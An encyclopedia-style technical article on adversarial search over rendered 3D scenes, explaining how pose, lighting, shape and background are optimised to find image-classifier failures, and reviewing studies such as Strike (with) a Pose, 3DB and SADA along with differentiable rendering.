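# Adversarial search over rendered 3D scenes, object poses and simulated conditions

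## How a renderer is searched for a classifier's mistakes

Adversarial search over rendered scenes tests computer vision systems. It uses a 3D model of an object, such as a school bus, and a renderer, a program that computes a 2D image from a description of a 3D scene. The description consists of numbers, called scene parameters, that set the position and orientation of the bus, the position of the camera and the lighting. An optimisation procedure repeatedly changes these numbers, renders the scene and passes the image to the vision system, to find an image that the system gets wrong but in which a person would still recognise the bus.

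The system under test is often an image classifier, a neural network that assigns each image to one category from a fixed list. Many experiments use classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, such as school bus. Others test programs that draw boxes around objects or trace their outlines. Closed-loop tests can involve whole driving systems, whose actions change the next image they receive.

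The method comes from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. The best-known ones are photographs with a faint pattern of noise added. A renderer lets a tester search for errors by changing the scene instead of the finished image. It can show things that are seldom photographed, such as a bus on its side, and the tester already knows the right answer, having put the bus there. It is much less clear whether the same error would occur with a real bus and a real camera. Rendered images differ from photographs of the same scene, and a model may behave differently on the two. Researchers call this difference the reality gap.

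### From scene to loss

The notation here follows, with small changes, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, whose school buses fooled a well-known classifier once they lay on their sides or came too close. Write w for the scene parameters under search and R(w) for the image that the renderer makes from them. The classifier f turns that image into a list of probabilities, one per category, and y is the true label. A loss function L measures how badly the answer fits the label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to y. It is 0 when that probability is 1, about 0.7 when it is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. The search then tries to solve

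maximise L(f(R(w)), y) over all w in W,

where W is the set of scenes that the tester allows. A high loss and a wrong answer usually go together, but they are different things. With 1,000 categories, "school bus" can have a probability of only 0.3 and still be the top answer.

The formula describes an untargeted search, which succeeds as soon as the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted search succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular wrong label chosen beforehand, so it raises the probability of that label. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, combine both in a cost function with one term that lowers the confidence in a label, usually the correct one, and another that raises the confidence in a chosen label. Leaving out the second term gives the untargeted search. Untargeted search is easier and suits most testing, but mistaking a bus for a lorry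 and mistaking it for a traffic sign are equal successes under it, even though a driving system would respond to the two quite differently.

The contents of w vary from study to study. Pose is the object's position and orientation relative to the camera, described by three translations and three rotations. Yaw turns the bus left or right, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tips it onto its side. Alcorn and colleagues let all three angles vary over the full circle and required only that the object's centre stay within the camera's view. Camera parameters cover the camera's position, orientation and sometimes zoom. Moving the camera around a bus shows the same sides as turning the bus, but the shading and background differ because the lamps and surroundings don't move with the camera.

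Describing light can take more numbers than describing pose. *Identifying Model Weakness with Adversarial Examiner* (Shu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes its scenes with 12 factors. Four place the camera, and eight set the direction and strength of a sun and the position and strength of a lamp. Liu and colleagues instead described the light arriving from all directions at once, using spherical harmonics, the counterpart on a sphere of a Fourier series. A short series can express only light that varies gently with direction, as most natural light does, so it keeps the search away from unnatural lighting. They also searched over shape by moving the corners of the small triangles that make up the object's surface. The 3D models that Alcorn and colleagues bought had 9,908 triangles on average, so a search over shape has thousands of free numbers, compared with six for pose.

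Layout, finally, means which objects are in the scene, where they stand and what is behind them. *LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool built on the game engine Unreal Engine 5. The tool stores rules for each scene, such as where the floor and the road are, so that a program can rearrange the objects and keep the scene plausible. The tool can also crowd a scene with objects of one kind or hide one object behind another.

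*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a general framework in which the user lists the changes that a model ought to withstand and picks a policy for searching their combinations. In one test, a classifier was highly accurate on an orange at twofold zoom but failed at the same zoom in front of one well-lit mountain landscape. Testing zoom alone or backgrounds alone could easily have missed this failure, so researchers have a good reason to vary several kinds of parameter together.

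### Average case and worst case

An ordinary test draws images from some distribution and reports the average loss or the share of correct answers, which can hide rare but serious mistakes. Shu and colleagues imagined a driving test with one million ordinary images, on which the car should keep going, and one image with a baby in front of the car. A car that never stops would get a nearly perfect score on this test.

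The ordinary score averages over both objects and the remaining scene parameters. Their alternative, the adversarial examiner, still averages over objects but takes the worst case over the scene parameters for each one. From each class they rendered the object that the classifier recognised with most confidence, and let the examiner choose nine of the 12 factors (the sun's direction was chosen at random and then fixed). In 500 steps, one search method lowered the average probability that AlexNet, an older classifier, gave the true class from about 64% to 2.3%. Another method lowered it from 60% to only 25% in the same number of steps.

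The gap between those two results shows that a better search may find a worse case than the "worst" one already found. A worst case also shows that a failure exists somewhere in W without showing how often anyone would meet it. An average over random poses does give a frequency, but for poses in which buses are upside down as often as upright. To turn either number into a failure rate on the road, one would need to know how often each scene occurs there.

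### Ways of searching

Random search draws scene parameters from W, renders each scene and keeps the ones with the highest loss. It needs only the model's outputs. A grid search goes through W at regular intervals, which works only when there are few parameters. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) used a grid to rotate and shift flat photographs, with 31 angles and five values for each direction of shift, or 775 combinations per image. This lowered an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 76% to 31%, with rotations of at most 30 degrees and shifts of about a tenth of the image. A grid with 31 values for each of the six pose parameters would take almost 900 million renders.

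The method of finite differences tries to do better than chance by measuring which way is uphill. It renders the scene twice, with one parameter slightly above and slightly below its present value, and divides the difference in loss by the distance between the two:

slope ≈ [L(θ + h/2) − L(θ − h/2)] / h.

In an example with invented numbers, a bus stands at a yaw of 40 degrees, and the search adjusts only that angle, with h set to 2 degrees. The renderer makes one image at 39 degrees and one at 41. The classifier gives "school bus" a probability of 0.60 for the first and 0.57 for the second, so the losses are 0.511 and 0.562. Dividing their difference, 0.051, by 2 gives a slope of about 0.026 per degree, which means the loss rises as the yaw increases. The search multiplies the slope by a step size, say 200, and increases the yaw by about 5 degrees, to roughly 45. If the slope stayed constant,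 the probability of "school bus" would now be about 0.51. The search then measures the slope again at the new angle. With six pose parameters, each step takes 12 renders, and this number grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which rules the method out for searches over thousands of surface points.

A differentiable renderer avoids this problem because, along with the image, it computes how fast each pixel changes with each scene parameter. The search can then pass the classifier's own gradients back through the image to all the parameters at once. *Differentiable Rendering* (Kato, Beker and colleagues, 2020), a survey, explains why ordinary renderers cannot do this. To colour a pixel, a renderer first picks the nearest triangle that covers it and then computes the colour from that triangle and the light. The colour computation is smooth, but the choice of triangle is not. A small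 movement of the bus leaves the choice unchanged until an edge crosses the pixel, when the colour jumps from the yellow of the bus to the colour of the sky. The derivative therefore misses the movement of an object's outline. Differentiable renderers approximate it, for example by blurring the edges so that several nearby triangles contribute to each pixel. The differentiable renderer that Alcorn and colleagues tried produced poorer images than their ordinary one and was several orders of magnitude slower.

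Gradients also help less than expected here. Engstrom and colleagues found that following the gradient was a much weaker attack than their grid search, because the loss has many local peaks as angle and shift vary, and the search gets stuck on them.

Evolution strategies search without using gradients. Hansen (2016) describes the best-known family of them in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*. In each round, the method draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, scores them and moves the centre of the distribution to a weighted average of the best ones. It also adapts the distribution's width and tilt so that it stretches in directions where progress is good. Hansen notes that such randomised searches cope well with rugged landscapes, which are full of jumps, ridges and local optima. A classifier's response to a turning object appears to be a landscape of this kind.

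Other methods keep the same loop of proposing, rendering, scoring and updating, but change how scenes are proposed. Shu and colleagues tried two. The first used reinforcement learning to train a small neural network to pick damaging values, which produced the fall to 2.3%. The second, Bayesian optimisation, fits a statistical model to the losses seen so far and uses it to pick the next scene. It works well with few renders but takes a lot of computation over long runs. The loop has changed little since. In 2026 Ma and colleagues trained a policy that draws camera positions on a sphere around an object from a bell-shaped distribution. They used it to spoil the outlines drawn by Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, and showed failures on common objects in simple surroundings.

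### Pixel attacks and texture attacks

The classic attack on a classifier starts from a photograph x that the model labels correctly and looks for a change δ to its pixels that maximises L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change. Under the most common norm, no pixel may change by more than ε, and a typical value is 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. The attack therefore stays close to the original photograph. Shu and colleagues point out that a scene search generally has no such starting point, since no particular lighting or camera angle is the original, so it has to search the whole of W.

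The bound on pixel changes ensures that the label still applies. If a photograph shows a bus, so does every image within a few brightness steps of it, and no one needs to check them. The bound cannot do this for a rotated bus, because turning the bus even a little moves its outline, and pixels along it switch between yellow and road. Along a sharp edge, a shift of one pixel can turn black into white, a change of 255 steps, or about 32 times the typical bound, yet a viewer would hardly notice it. A bound large enough to admit the rotation would also admit a great many images that no longer show a bus. Liu and colleagues compared pixel changes with changes of light and shape at the same large pixel norm, about 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their pixel attack produced an unrealistic image, whereas the changes of light and shape produced images that still looked natural.

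Engstrom and colleagues found that a model's resistance to small pixel changes is largely independent of its resistance to rotations and shifts, so training it to resist pixel changes does not also make it resist rotations and shifts.

Attacks on texture are closer to the subject because they also use a renderer. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues optimised the surface colours of a 3D turtle model so that a classifier would label it a rifle. At each step, they rendered the turtle in a batch of random poses, distances and lighting conditions, then adjusted the colours to increase the average log-probability of "rifle", minus a penalty for visible changes from the original colours. They then 3D-printed the turtle and photographed it from various viewpoints. In 100 photographs, the classifier labelled it a rifle 82 times, another incorrect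 class 16 times and a turtle twice.

Athalye and colleagues optimised an object's surface over sampled poses, whereas Alcorn and colleagues used a pose search, which leaves the surface unchanged and optimises the pose. The turtle shows that an error designed in a renderer can survive printing and photography. However, someone has to make the turtle, whereas an unaltered bus can end up in a pose that causes an error without anyone intending it.

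### Keeping the true label clear

Without a pixel bound, something else has to guarantee that the label y is still right. Even if the 3D file contains a bus, people may be unable to name it when it is seen from directly underneath, or from so close that yellow paint fills the frame. The classifier's error is then weak evidence of a fault in the classifier. Shu and colleagues require every image in the allowed set to keep its label "as judged by humans". In practice, testers mostly try to meet this condition by choosing ranges for the parameters, but those ranges are guesses until someone checks whether people can recognise the images.

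*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) includes human judgement in its definition of an adversarial example. A changed image counts only if the label people most often give it is the same as for the original, the model gives it a different label, and people do not notice the alteration. The third requirement makes sense for doctored photographs but has no obvious place in a pose search, where a bus may visibly lie on its roof. In the paper's experiment with 346 participants, none of six published attacks meant to look natural passed as unmodified. Noticing tampering is a different task from naming an object, but the result suggests that researchers' own impressions of how people see their images are a poor substitute for asking people.

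### Why researchers gave up the small-perturbation limit

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) reviewed the literature on defences and found more than fifty papers that used the same threat model, in which the attacker receives a random correctly labelled image and may change it only slightly. They could not find a compelling example of a real system whose attackers would be bound by that rule. For example, someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop the picture as much as viewers will tolerate, and a spammer can create an image from scratch.

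The best-known example from Gilmer and colleagues is a stop sign. Many papers had warned that an attacker might make tiny changes to a sign so that self-driving cars would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues replied that knocking the sign over takes far less skill, and that wind also blows signs over, so a car has to cope with fallen signs whether or not anyone attacks it. They also tested what was then the strongest defence against small pixel changes to handwritten digits. When they altered only the background around each digit, with no limit on the size of the change, the defended model classified none of the digits correctly.

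"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" proposes a range of rules for attackers instead of a single one, from changes that nobody can detect, through changes that preserve the content, to inputs with no constraint at all. A search over poses fits best under what the paper calls content-constrained input, where the attacker can use any picture that shows a given object, such as a bus.

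*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which defenders would submit a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or nothing, and attackers could send it any image. An attack would succeed if a panel of human judges agreed unanimously on the label and the model confidently gave the other one. To prevent a model from always abstaining, the contest would require it to answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. The main prize would go to the first defence that stayed unbroken for 90 days. The stated aim was a model that makes no confident mistakes, which would protect against accidents as well as attacks. Protecting against accidents is the more natural motive for searching rendered scenes, since few attackers could physically arrange a scene such as an overturned bus.

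Giving up the limit on pixel changes makes methods harder to compare. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that resistance to small pixel changes remains largely unsolved and was always necessary but not sufficient for robustness. But it was a precise problem on which researchers could compare methods. Work on language models has since moved to attackers who may enter anything, where the paper reports that progress is harder to measure. Scene search keeps some of that precision because W is an explicit list of ranges that another team can copy. Liu and colleagues proposed such limits on light and geometry instead of pixels. These limits make two searches comparable but, unlike a small pixel bound, do not ensure that the original label still suits the new image. A 30-degree tilt leaves a bus seen from the side easy to recognise, but if the camera already looks up steeply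 from below, the same tilt can leave only the underside in view.

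## Experiments that vary an object's pose

Alcorn and colleagues started this line of work by testing a classifier on images of single objects against a plain grey background, varying almost nothing but the pose. They chose 30 ImageNet categories that might turn up in traffic, including 20 kinds of vehicle and 10 other categories such as traffic light, umbrella and German shepherd. They bought about 100 3D models and kept one per category, accepting only models that looked realistic to them and that the classifier recognised with high confidence. A poor likeness is therefore an unlikely reason for the classifier's later failures.

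The classifier, Google's Inception-v3, labels 77.45% of ImageNet photographs correctly. As a check, Alcorn and colleagues rendered 36 ordinary views of each object, keeping it upright and turning it about its vertical axis in 30-degree steps at each of three distances. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of these correctly. The check is an imperfect baseline because it used a white background and the differentiable renderer, whereas the main experiment used a grey background and an ordinary renderer.

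The next experiment used three million random poses per object, with any rotation, any position that kept the object's centre in the frame and any depth within a range of 28 units. Inception-v3 classified 0.29% of the poses correctly for the jeep and 49.88% for the umbrella. The median over the 30 objects was 3.09%, which is the basis for the paper's claim that networks misclassify 97% of the pose space. The school bus, at 3.48%, is typical. The mean works out at about 7%, because accuracy was much higher on a few objects than on the rest.

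The 30 objects together received 990 of the 1,000 possible labels. Errors with a probability of at least 0.7 alone covered 797 labels, with a median of 240 different wrong labels per object. These confident errors were spread throughout the pose space, while correct answers were concentrated at a few angles and close to the camera. Many of the other errors had low confidence. The typical probability of the top label was 0.21 when it was wrong and 0.41 when it was right.

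### What the 3% measures

The 3% is an average over a space that Alcorn and colleagues chose, and much of that space is hard for reasons other than rotation. The ordinary views put the object 4 to 8 units from the camera. In the matching set-up for the differentiable renderer, distances ran from 2 to 30 units, so nearly four fifths of uniform draws would put the object farther away than any ordinary view. Other draws put it so close to the camera, or so near the edge of the picture, that part of it is cut off.

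Sampling the pitch angle uniformly also favours steep poses. The nose of the bus points within 30 degrees of straight up or straight down in a third of the draws, compared with about 13% if every orientation were equally likely. Alcorn and colleagues deliberately left out the background to study how the network recognises the object itself, but a bus on a road comes with more clues, such as the road and sky. They also concede that assigning an object in an arbitrary pose to one of the object categories is an ill-posed task.

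A small extra test on balls partly shows how much of the failure comes from distance and framing alone, since a ball looks much the same however it turns. With the same random search, the error rates for three footballs were 4%, 4% and 5%, so being small or off-centre did little harm for an object with a distinctive pattern. But a volleyball and a table-tennis ball had error rates of 47% and 48%, though the wrong labels were often reasonable, such as "golf ball". Five balls are too few to settle how much distance and framing matter, and Alcorn and colleagues leave open whether the footballs did well because of their black and white pattern or because the training photographs show them from all sides.

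The scoring is also strict. ImageNet has separate labels for minivan, beach wagon, police van and jeep, and mistaking one for another counts as an error. The eight lowest scores in the experiment all belong to road vehicles of this sort.

In 2023, Abbas and Deny used the same pipeline to test milder conditions in *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*. They rotated 17 objects of fixed size about one axis at a time, mostly against suitable backgrounds. Across 38 networks, accuracy fell by an average of 29.5 percentage points compared with nearly upright views, and no network lost more than 45.5. Newer models account for some of the improvement on 3%, but the 38 networks also included some weaker ones trained on ImageNet alone. When Abbas and Deny rotated the objects about all three axes at once and also varied their size, the loss grew to between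 24.5 and 78.2 points.

They could predict most of that extra loss by multiplying the accuracies measured for each change alone. If a network is right on a fraction p of rotated images and a fraction q of rescaled ones, it is right on roughly p × q of the images that are both rotated and rescaled. Five independent changes that each halve accuracy would therefore leave 3%. Alcorn and colleagues varied six parameters at once, so accuracy that low needn't mean that any single change lowers it drastically.

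The claim that most of the pose space is misclassified therefore holds for the range of poses sampled, and a tester could substantially raise or lower the misclassification rate by changing that range.

### Small turns from a correct view

Alcorn and colleagues tested the separate claim that a small turn from a correctly recognised view can cause an error. This claim depends much less on where the limits lie. For each object, they took 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. From each pose, they resampled one parameter 100 times over its whole range and kept the other five fixed. The table gives medians over the objects.

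| Parameter redrawn | Share of redraws that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31 degrees |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02 degrees |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17 degrees |

If anything, the last column overstates how far an object has to move to cause an error. A hundred random angles are 3.6 degrees apart on average, so the search could have missed a narrow range of angles closer to the starting pose that also cause errors.

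The starting poses in the table came from the random draws, so many were already odd, and the network was often not very sure of them. The table therefore doesn't show that a bus standing normally on the road becomes unrecognisable when it tilts by 8 degrees. In the yaw tests, turning an upright object right round at a moderate distance left 83% of the labels correct, while turning it from one of these random starting poses made 69% of them wrong.

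Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the same fragility in a much more restricted set of poses. They kept the object centred and varied only the camera's direction around it and angle above it, so neither distance nor framing can explain the failures they found. They used 100 shapes from ten categories and rendered about 4,000 views of each. The resulting maps contain what they call traps, areas of failure surrounded by views on which the network is confident. With one teapot, a small change in the camera's direction reduced Inception-v3's confidence from 100% to almost zero, although people in the laboratory recognised the teapot from every side.

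A full map is affordable only with very few parameters, so Hamdi and Ghanem also grew a region outwards from a single view. For one angle u, let f(u) be the probability of the correct label, [a, b] the current range and [A, B] a slightly wider one around it. One version of their method adjusts a and b to minimise

∫ f(u) du over [A, B] − 2 ∫ f(u) du over [a, b].

This is the confidence in the thin border minus the confidence inside, so the region settles where the network's confidence is high inside it and low just outside. In practice the method evaluates f only at the corners of the region. The number of corners doubles with each new parameter, but evaluating them takes far less computation than evaluating a full grid.

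On average, the regions covered 16.79% of the two-angle space for ResNet-50 and 7.92% for Inception-v3, even though Inception-v3 makes slightly fewer mistakes on photographs. They covered 8.87% for AlexNet, which makes nearly twice as many mistakes. Accuracy on photographs evidently doesn't guarantee stable predictions when the camera moves. The ranking may have favoured ResNet-50, because Hamdi and Ghanem chose shapes based on their average score from ResNet. Their shapes also came from a public collection. Alcorn and colleagues had avoided such collections because most of the 3D models in them lack realistic surfaces.

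### Searching for a chosen wrong label

Random poses already cause many errors, so an optimiser adds little to an untargeted search in this space. Alcorn and colleagues used an optimiser for the harder task of producing a particular wrong label. For each object, they made 50 attempts at each of the 50 most frequent wrong labels. Each attempt started from the best of 300 random poses and ran for 100 steps.

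Random search, concentrated on the two most promising depths, reached the target label in a median of 78% of attempts, with a median target probability of 0.29. The corresponding medians for gradient descent with finite differences were 92% and 0.41. These figures are high partly because random sampling had already reached every target at least once.

The comparison is also uneven because the finite-difference method used far more renders. It stored each angle as a sine and a cosine, which gave it nine numbers to adjust. At two renders per number, its hundred steps take 1,800 renders, while random search takes 100. Even so, the slope clearly carries some information. Starting from the best of 300 poses probably helped the search avoid the local peaks that had trapped gradient-based search in Engstrom and colleagues' tests on flat photographs.

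Gradients from the differentiable renderer reached the target in only 32% of attempts, with a probability of 0.22. Alcorn and colleagues warn that this result is not directly comparable with the other two. They had to tune the differentiable renderer's lighting by hand to resemble the ordinary renderer's, and divide the objects' surfaces into smaller triangles in a separate step. Small differences still remained. Even so, they judged the finite-difference gradients to be more stable and informative.

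### Other models and other light

Errors found by searching against one model would matter less if they were specific to that model. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9 and tested two other ImageNet classifiers on the images. AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%.

Those numbers are less impressive than they sound, because AlexNet also got 99.67% of random poses of the same objects wrong when Alcorn and colleagues measured it as the baseline for a retraining experiment. The poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified were therefore little harder for AlexNet than random ones. It is more telling that the networks sometimes chose the same wrong label out of 1,000. AlexNet's wrong label matched Inception-v3's in 10.1% of AlexNet's errors, and ResNet-50's matched in 27.7% of its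 own.

The test on YOLOv3 has a better control. YOLOv3 is an object detector, which draws boxes around objects and labels them, and it was trained on a different collection of photographs with only 80 categories. Thirteen of the objects had a counterpart among those categories. YOLOv3 was correct on 81.03% of the poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly with high confidence, but on only 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, so many of the same poses are hard for both systems. For the school bus, YOLOv3 was correct on four of 1,350 images.

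The coarser labels also ease the concern that the scoring was too strict. For a police van, "car" counted as correct, yet YOLOv3 gave that label in only 4% of the difficult poses, so confusion between similar vehicles can't explain such failures.

One plausible cause is that the training photographs rarely show these poses, since people seldom photograph a bus from below, for example. For several categories, Alcorn and colleagues searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs in each for the nearest matches to the failing poses and found none that looked similar. They measured similarity using AlexNet's internal features, so the result is suggestive at best. A network could also be fragile around poses it has seen many times, and both explanations could be true.

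Changing the light made less difference than changing the pose. Alcorn and colleagues ran the random search under bright, medium and dark white light, always shining straight down. For the typical object, accuracy differed by 2.29 percentage points between the best and worst settings, which is small in absolute terms but large relative to a median accuracy of 3.09%. The 50 most frequent labels overlapped by 47% across the three settings, so brightness affected which mistakes occurred. The test did not cover coloured light or light from a low angle.

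### Combining pose with background, texture and contents

Varying only an object's pose does not show whether a model fails because of the pose itself or because of something the pose brings into view. Leclerc and colleagues built 3DB to separate such causes. Its basic unit is the control, a function that takes a scene and numerical settings and returns a changed scene. Some controls act before rendering and change, for example, the pose, zoom, surface texture, daylight or an obstacle in front of the object. Others alter the finished image, for example by adding noise. 3DB stores the model's answer with each combination of settings, so users can later hold one control fixed and average over the others. The supplied search policies draw settings at random or from a grid, so they measure average performance more than worst cases, although users can add an optimiser.

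The experiments used ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, and objects from 16 ImageNet categories. Accuracy varied strongly with orientation for asymmetric objects such as a drill and much less for a tennis ball or a baseball, consistent with the result for footballs.

Background also had a large effect on accuracy. With poses and sizes drawn at random, average accuracy in front of a grey pier was a fifth of that in a factory yard. Leclerc and colleagues then put a coffee mug into 408 surroundings. The classifier was most accurate when the mug was in front of skies, fields and mountains and least accurate when it was indoors or in cities, which is odd if the classifier relies on the places where mugs usually stand. They attribute this to clutter, since accuracy was lower for backgrounds with more edges. But each background also lit the object, so these comparisons don't separate the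 effect of scenery from that of lighting.

Texture had the largest effect. Leclerc and colleagues gave objects the skin textures of seven animals, such as zebra and crocodile, and re-rendered scenes that ResNet-18 had labelled correctly. Accuracy fell by 90 to 95%, and the new labels usually matched the skin better than the shape. One exception was a jug, which the network most often labelled "vase". Vases in the training photographs have many different surfaces, so the network may have had to learn their shape.

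The mug gave the best example of tracing a failure to its cause. Because 3DB can record which point of an object's surface each pixel shows, Leclerc and colleagues could compute accuracy over the images in which a given part was visible. For the mug, accuracy dropped when its inside was visible. Viewpoint alone could explain this, but so could the missing coffee, since this mug was empty and mugs in the training photographs usually contain coffee. So they wrote a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and compared the model's predictions from the same viewpoint.

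The predicted label was the same for every mixture in the mug in only 20.7% of viewpoints. "Coffee mug" was most likely when the mug held coffee, while other mixtures made labels such as "bucket" and "pill bottle" more likely. Someone searching over pose alone would have attributed all of these changes to the camera angle. However, the mug was an unreliable test object, because ResNet-18 recognised it only 13.4% of the time even in an easy pose on a white background, compared with 42% for photographs of mugs.

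Leclerc and colleagues also tested whether the failures occur in photographs of real objects. They modelled a real studio room in 3D and collected physical objects that had 3D models or that they could scan. For each object, they picked ten rendered scenes with realistic poses, five that ResNet-18 had labelled correctly and five that it had mislabelled. They then recreated each scene in the room and photographed it, lining up the object with a phone app that overlaid the rendering on the camera's view.

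The classifier was right on both the rendering and the photograph, or wrong on both, in 85% of cases. It had failed on the renderings of half the scenes, so even if every disagreement fell in that half, at least 70% of those failures recurred in the photographs. This is good evidence that the errors were not just artifacts of the renderer. However, the conditions were favourable, since the room was modelled for the experiment and textures were adjusted by hand. Even so, agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill. In the version of the paper published in 2022, Leclerc and colleagues list the need for high-quality 3D models and their focus on single-object scenes as limitations.

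### Learning where the failures lie

Most searches return single scenes. In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2018) aimed to describe the whole set of failing scenes, so that a tester could draw new failures from it. They tested YOLOv3 on 100 shapes from 12 categories, placed in an urban scene with eight parameters: three for the camera (its distance and two angles), two for the angles of the lamp, and three for the object's colour.

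For each category, Hamdi and colleagues rendered 20,000 random scenes and kept the 100 in which YOLOv3 gave the lowest confidence to the right label. They then trained a generative adversarial network on the settings of these 100 scenes. In this pair of networks, a generator produces new settings and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from the originals, until the new settings resemble the originals. They drew 250 scenes from the generator and counted a failure if the confidence in the right label was 0.3 or less.

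Random scenes failed about 46% of the time, and scenes from the generator failed 74.5% of the time. A second round, which added the generator's own proposals to the pool before picking the worst 100 again, raised this to 80.5%. Bayesian optimisation reached 56.1%. The failure rate rose from 13.3% to 65.8% for bicycles, but only from about 11% to 33% for aeroplanes. Views from above, towards the front or the rear, usually caused the failures.

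The generator probably did not learn the whole set of failures. On a scale from −1 to 1, random settings had a standard deviation of 0.58 per parameter, while the generator's settings had 0.12, or 0.10 after the second round. So it mostly produced bad scenes from a small region, as expected after training on the worst 100 of 20,000. This is useful for producing failures, but a tester who fixed the failures in that region might miss many others.

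Hamdi and colleagues used the same method on a simulated car, varying the weather and the height and tilt of its camera. On a route between two random points, the car failed 48% of the time with random settings and 100% of the time with settings the method chose. Some of the simpler methods also reached 100%, with only three parameters to search. The weather had little effect, but slight changes in the camera's position mattered, probably because the driving program had trained in several kinds of weather but always with the same camera. For a simulated racing drone, the method designed the course and learned to include sharp turns.

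In experiments by Hamdi and colleagues, views and lamp positions learned on crude 3D models made the detector fail on detailed models less often than random settings did. Settings learned on a crude car worked 96.4% of the time on that car but never on a detailed, textured one, where random settings worked 26% of the time. Settings learned on a crude motorbike worked on two detailed motorbikes 0.8% and 3.2% of the time, against 10.4% and 13.2% for random settings. In the other direction, settings learned on the detailed car worked on the crude one 90.4% of the time, against 70.4% for random settings.

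Errors found on a rough model can thus be almost useless for predicting errors on a better model of the same kind of object, let alone on the object itself. How well errors transfer also depends on their kind. When the search instead placed a pole in front of the object, failures from the crude motorbike carried over to the detailed ones more than 90% of the time, perhaps because a pole hides much the same parts of each model.

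Finally, Hamdi and colleagues photographed a toy motorbike under a desk lamp. YOLOv3 failed to recognise the toy in 21% of the photographs that used the generator's camera and lamp positions, compared with 4.3% for random positions.

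## Experiments that follow gradients through the renderer

The searches over pose did not need a differentiable renderer because they adjusted only a few parameters. Lighting and surface shape can have far more, so from 2017 on several groups searched over them by following gradients through the renderer. Most of these groups started from a scene that the classifier got right and looked for a small change that would make the classifier fail, whereas Alcorn and colleagues had sampled the whole pose space.

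### From the loss to a lamp

Let I_p be the brightness of pixel p and w one scene parameter, such as the strength of a lamp. The chain rule gives the slope of the loss as

∂L/∂w = Σ_p (∂L/∂I_p) × (∂I_p/∂w).

The first factor comes from the classifier and is the same gradient that a pixel attack uses. The second comes from the renderer and is how much each pixel changes as the lamp gets stronger.

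In an example with invented numbers, an image has two pixels, and a stronger lamp brightens the left one by 0.4 per unit and the right one by 0.1. The loss rises by 0.5 for each unit of brightness on the left and falls by 3 for each unit on the right. The slope of the loss with respect to the lamp's strength is 0.5 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.1 = −0.1, so the search dims the lamp a little. A pixel attack would brighten the left pixel and darken the right one, and both changes would raise the loss. The lamp brightens or dims both pixels together, so most of its effect on the loss cancels out.

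Shape needs a longer chain. In the method of Liu and colleagues, moving a corner of a triangle tilts the triangle. The tilt changes its normal, the direction in which it faces, and this changes how much light it reflects. With V for the corners and N for the normals, the slope is

∂L/∂V = ∂L/∂I × ∂I/∂N × ∂N/∂V.

### Where the chain breaks

The chain of derivatives breaks at an object's outline, because an ordinary renderer's derivative misses the outline's movement. Suppose a bus with brightness 0.9 covers a fraction a of a pixel, and a road with brightness 0.2 covers the rest. The pixel's brightness is 0.9a + 0.2(1 − a). If the bus moves sideways by a tenth of a pixel and a increases by 0.1, the pixel brightens by 0.07, so the true slope is 0.7 per pixel. But a renderer that averages the colours at a few points inside the pixel computes a slope of zero, because a tiny movement changes none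 of those colours.

Li (2019), in *Differentiable Visual Computing*, works out what is missing. Let α be a function that is positive on the bus's side of the edge and negative on the other side, θ a step function that is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones, and f the colour of the bus. The product rule then splits the gradient of the bus's contribution to the pixel in two:

∇ ∬ θ(α) f dx dy = ∬ δ(α) ∇α f dx dy + ∬ θ(α) ∇f dx dy.

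The last term covers changes of colour within the surface, which ordinary sampling handles well. The term before it contains δ, the Dirac delta, which is zero everywhere except on the edge. Random points have no chance of landing there, so ordinary sampling misses the term.

Li fixes this by sampling extra points along the edges and subtracting the colour on one side from the colour on the other. For the bus this gives 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, the right answer. If another object hides the edge, the colours on both sides are the same and the edge adds nothing. The method also handles shadow edges. It takes roughly 10 to 20 times as long as rendering the image alone, but finite differences usually needed 100 to 1,000 times as many samples to reach the same precision.

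Two earlier differentiable renderers, OpenDR and Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, are faster but cruder. They use colour differences between neighbouring pixels in the finished image to estimate how each pixel will change. Li tested them on a flat plate under a nearby lamp. When the plate slides to the right and the lamp stays put, the bright spot doesn't move, so only the pixels at the plate's border should change. Both renderers also gave non-zero gradients in the middle of the plate, as if the bright spot moved with it. Such errors may partly explain why a differentiable renderer did so badly in Alcorn and colleagues' pose search.

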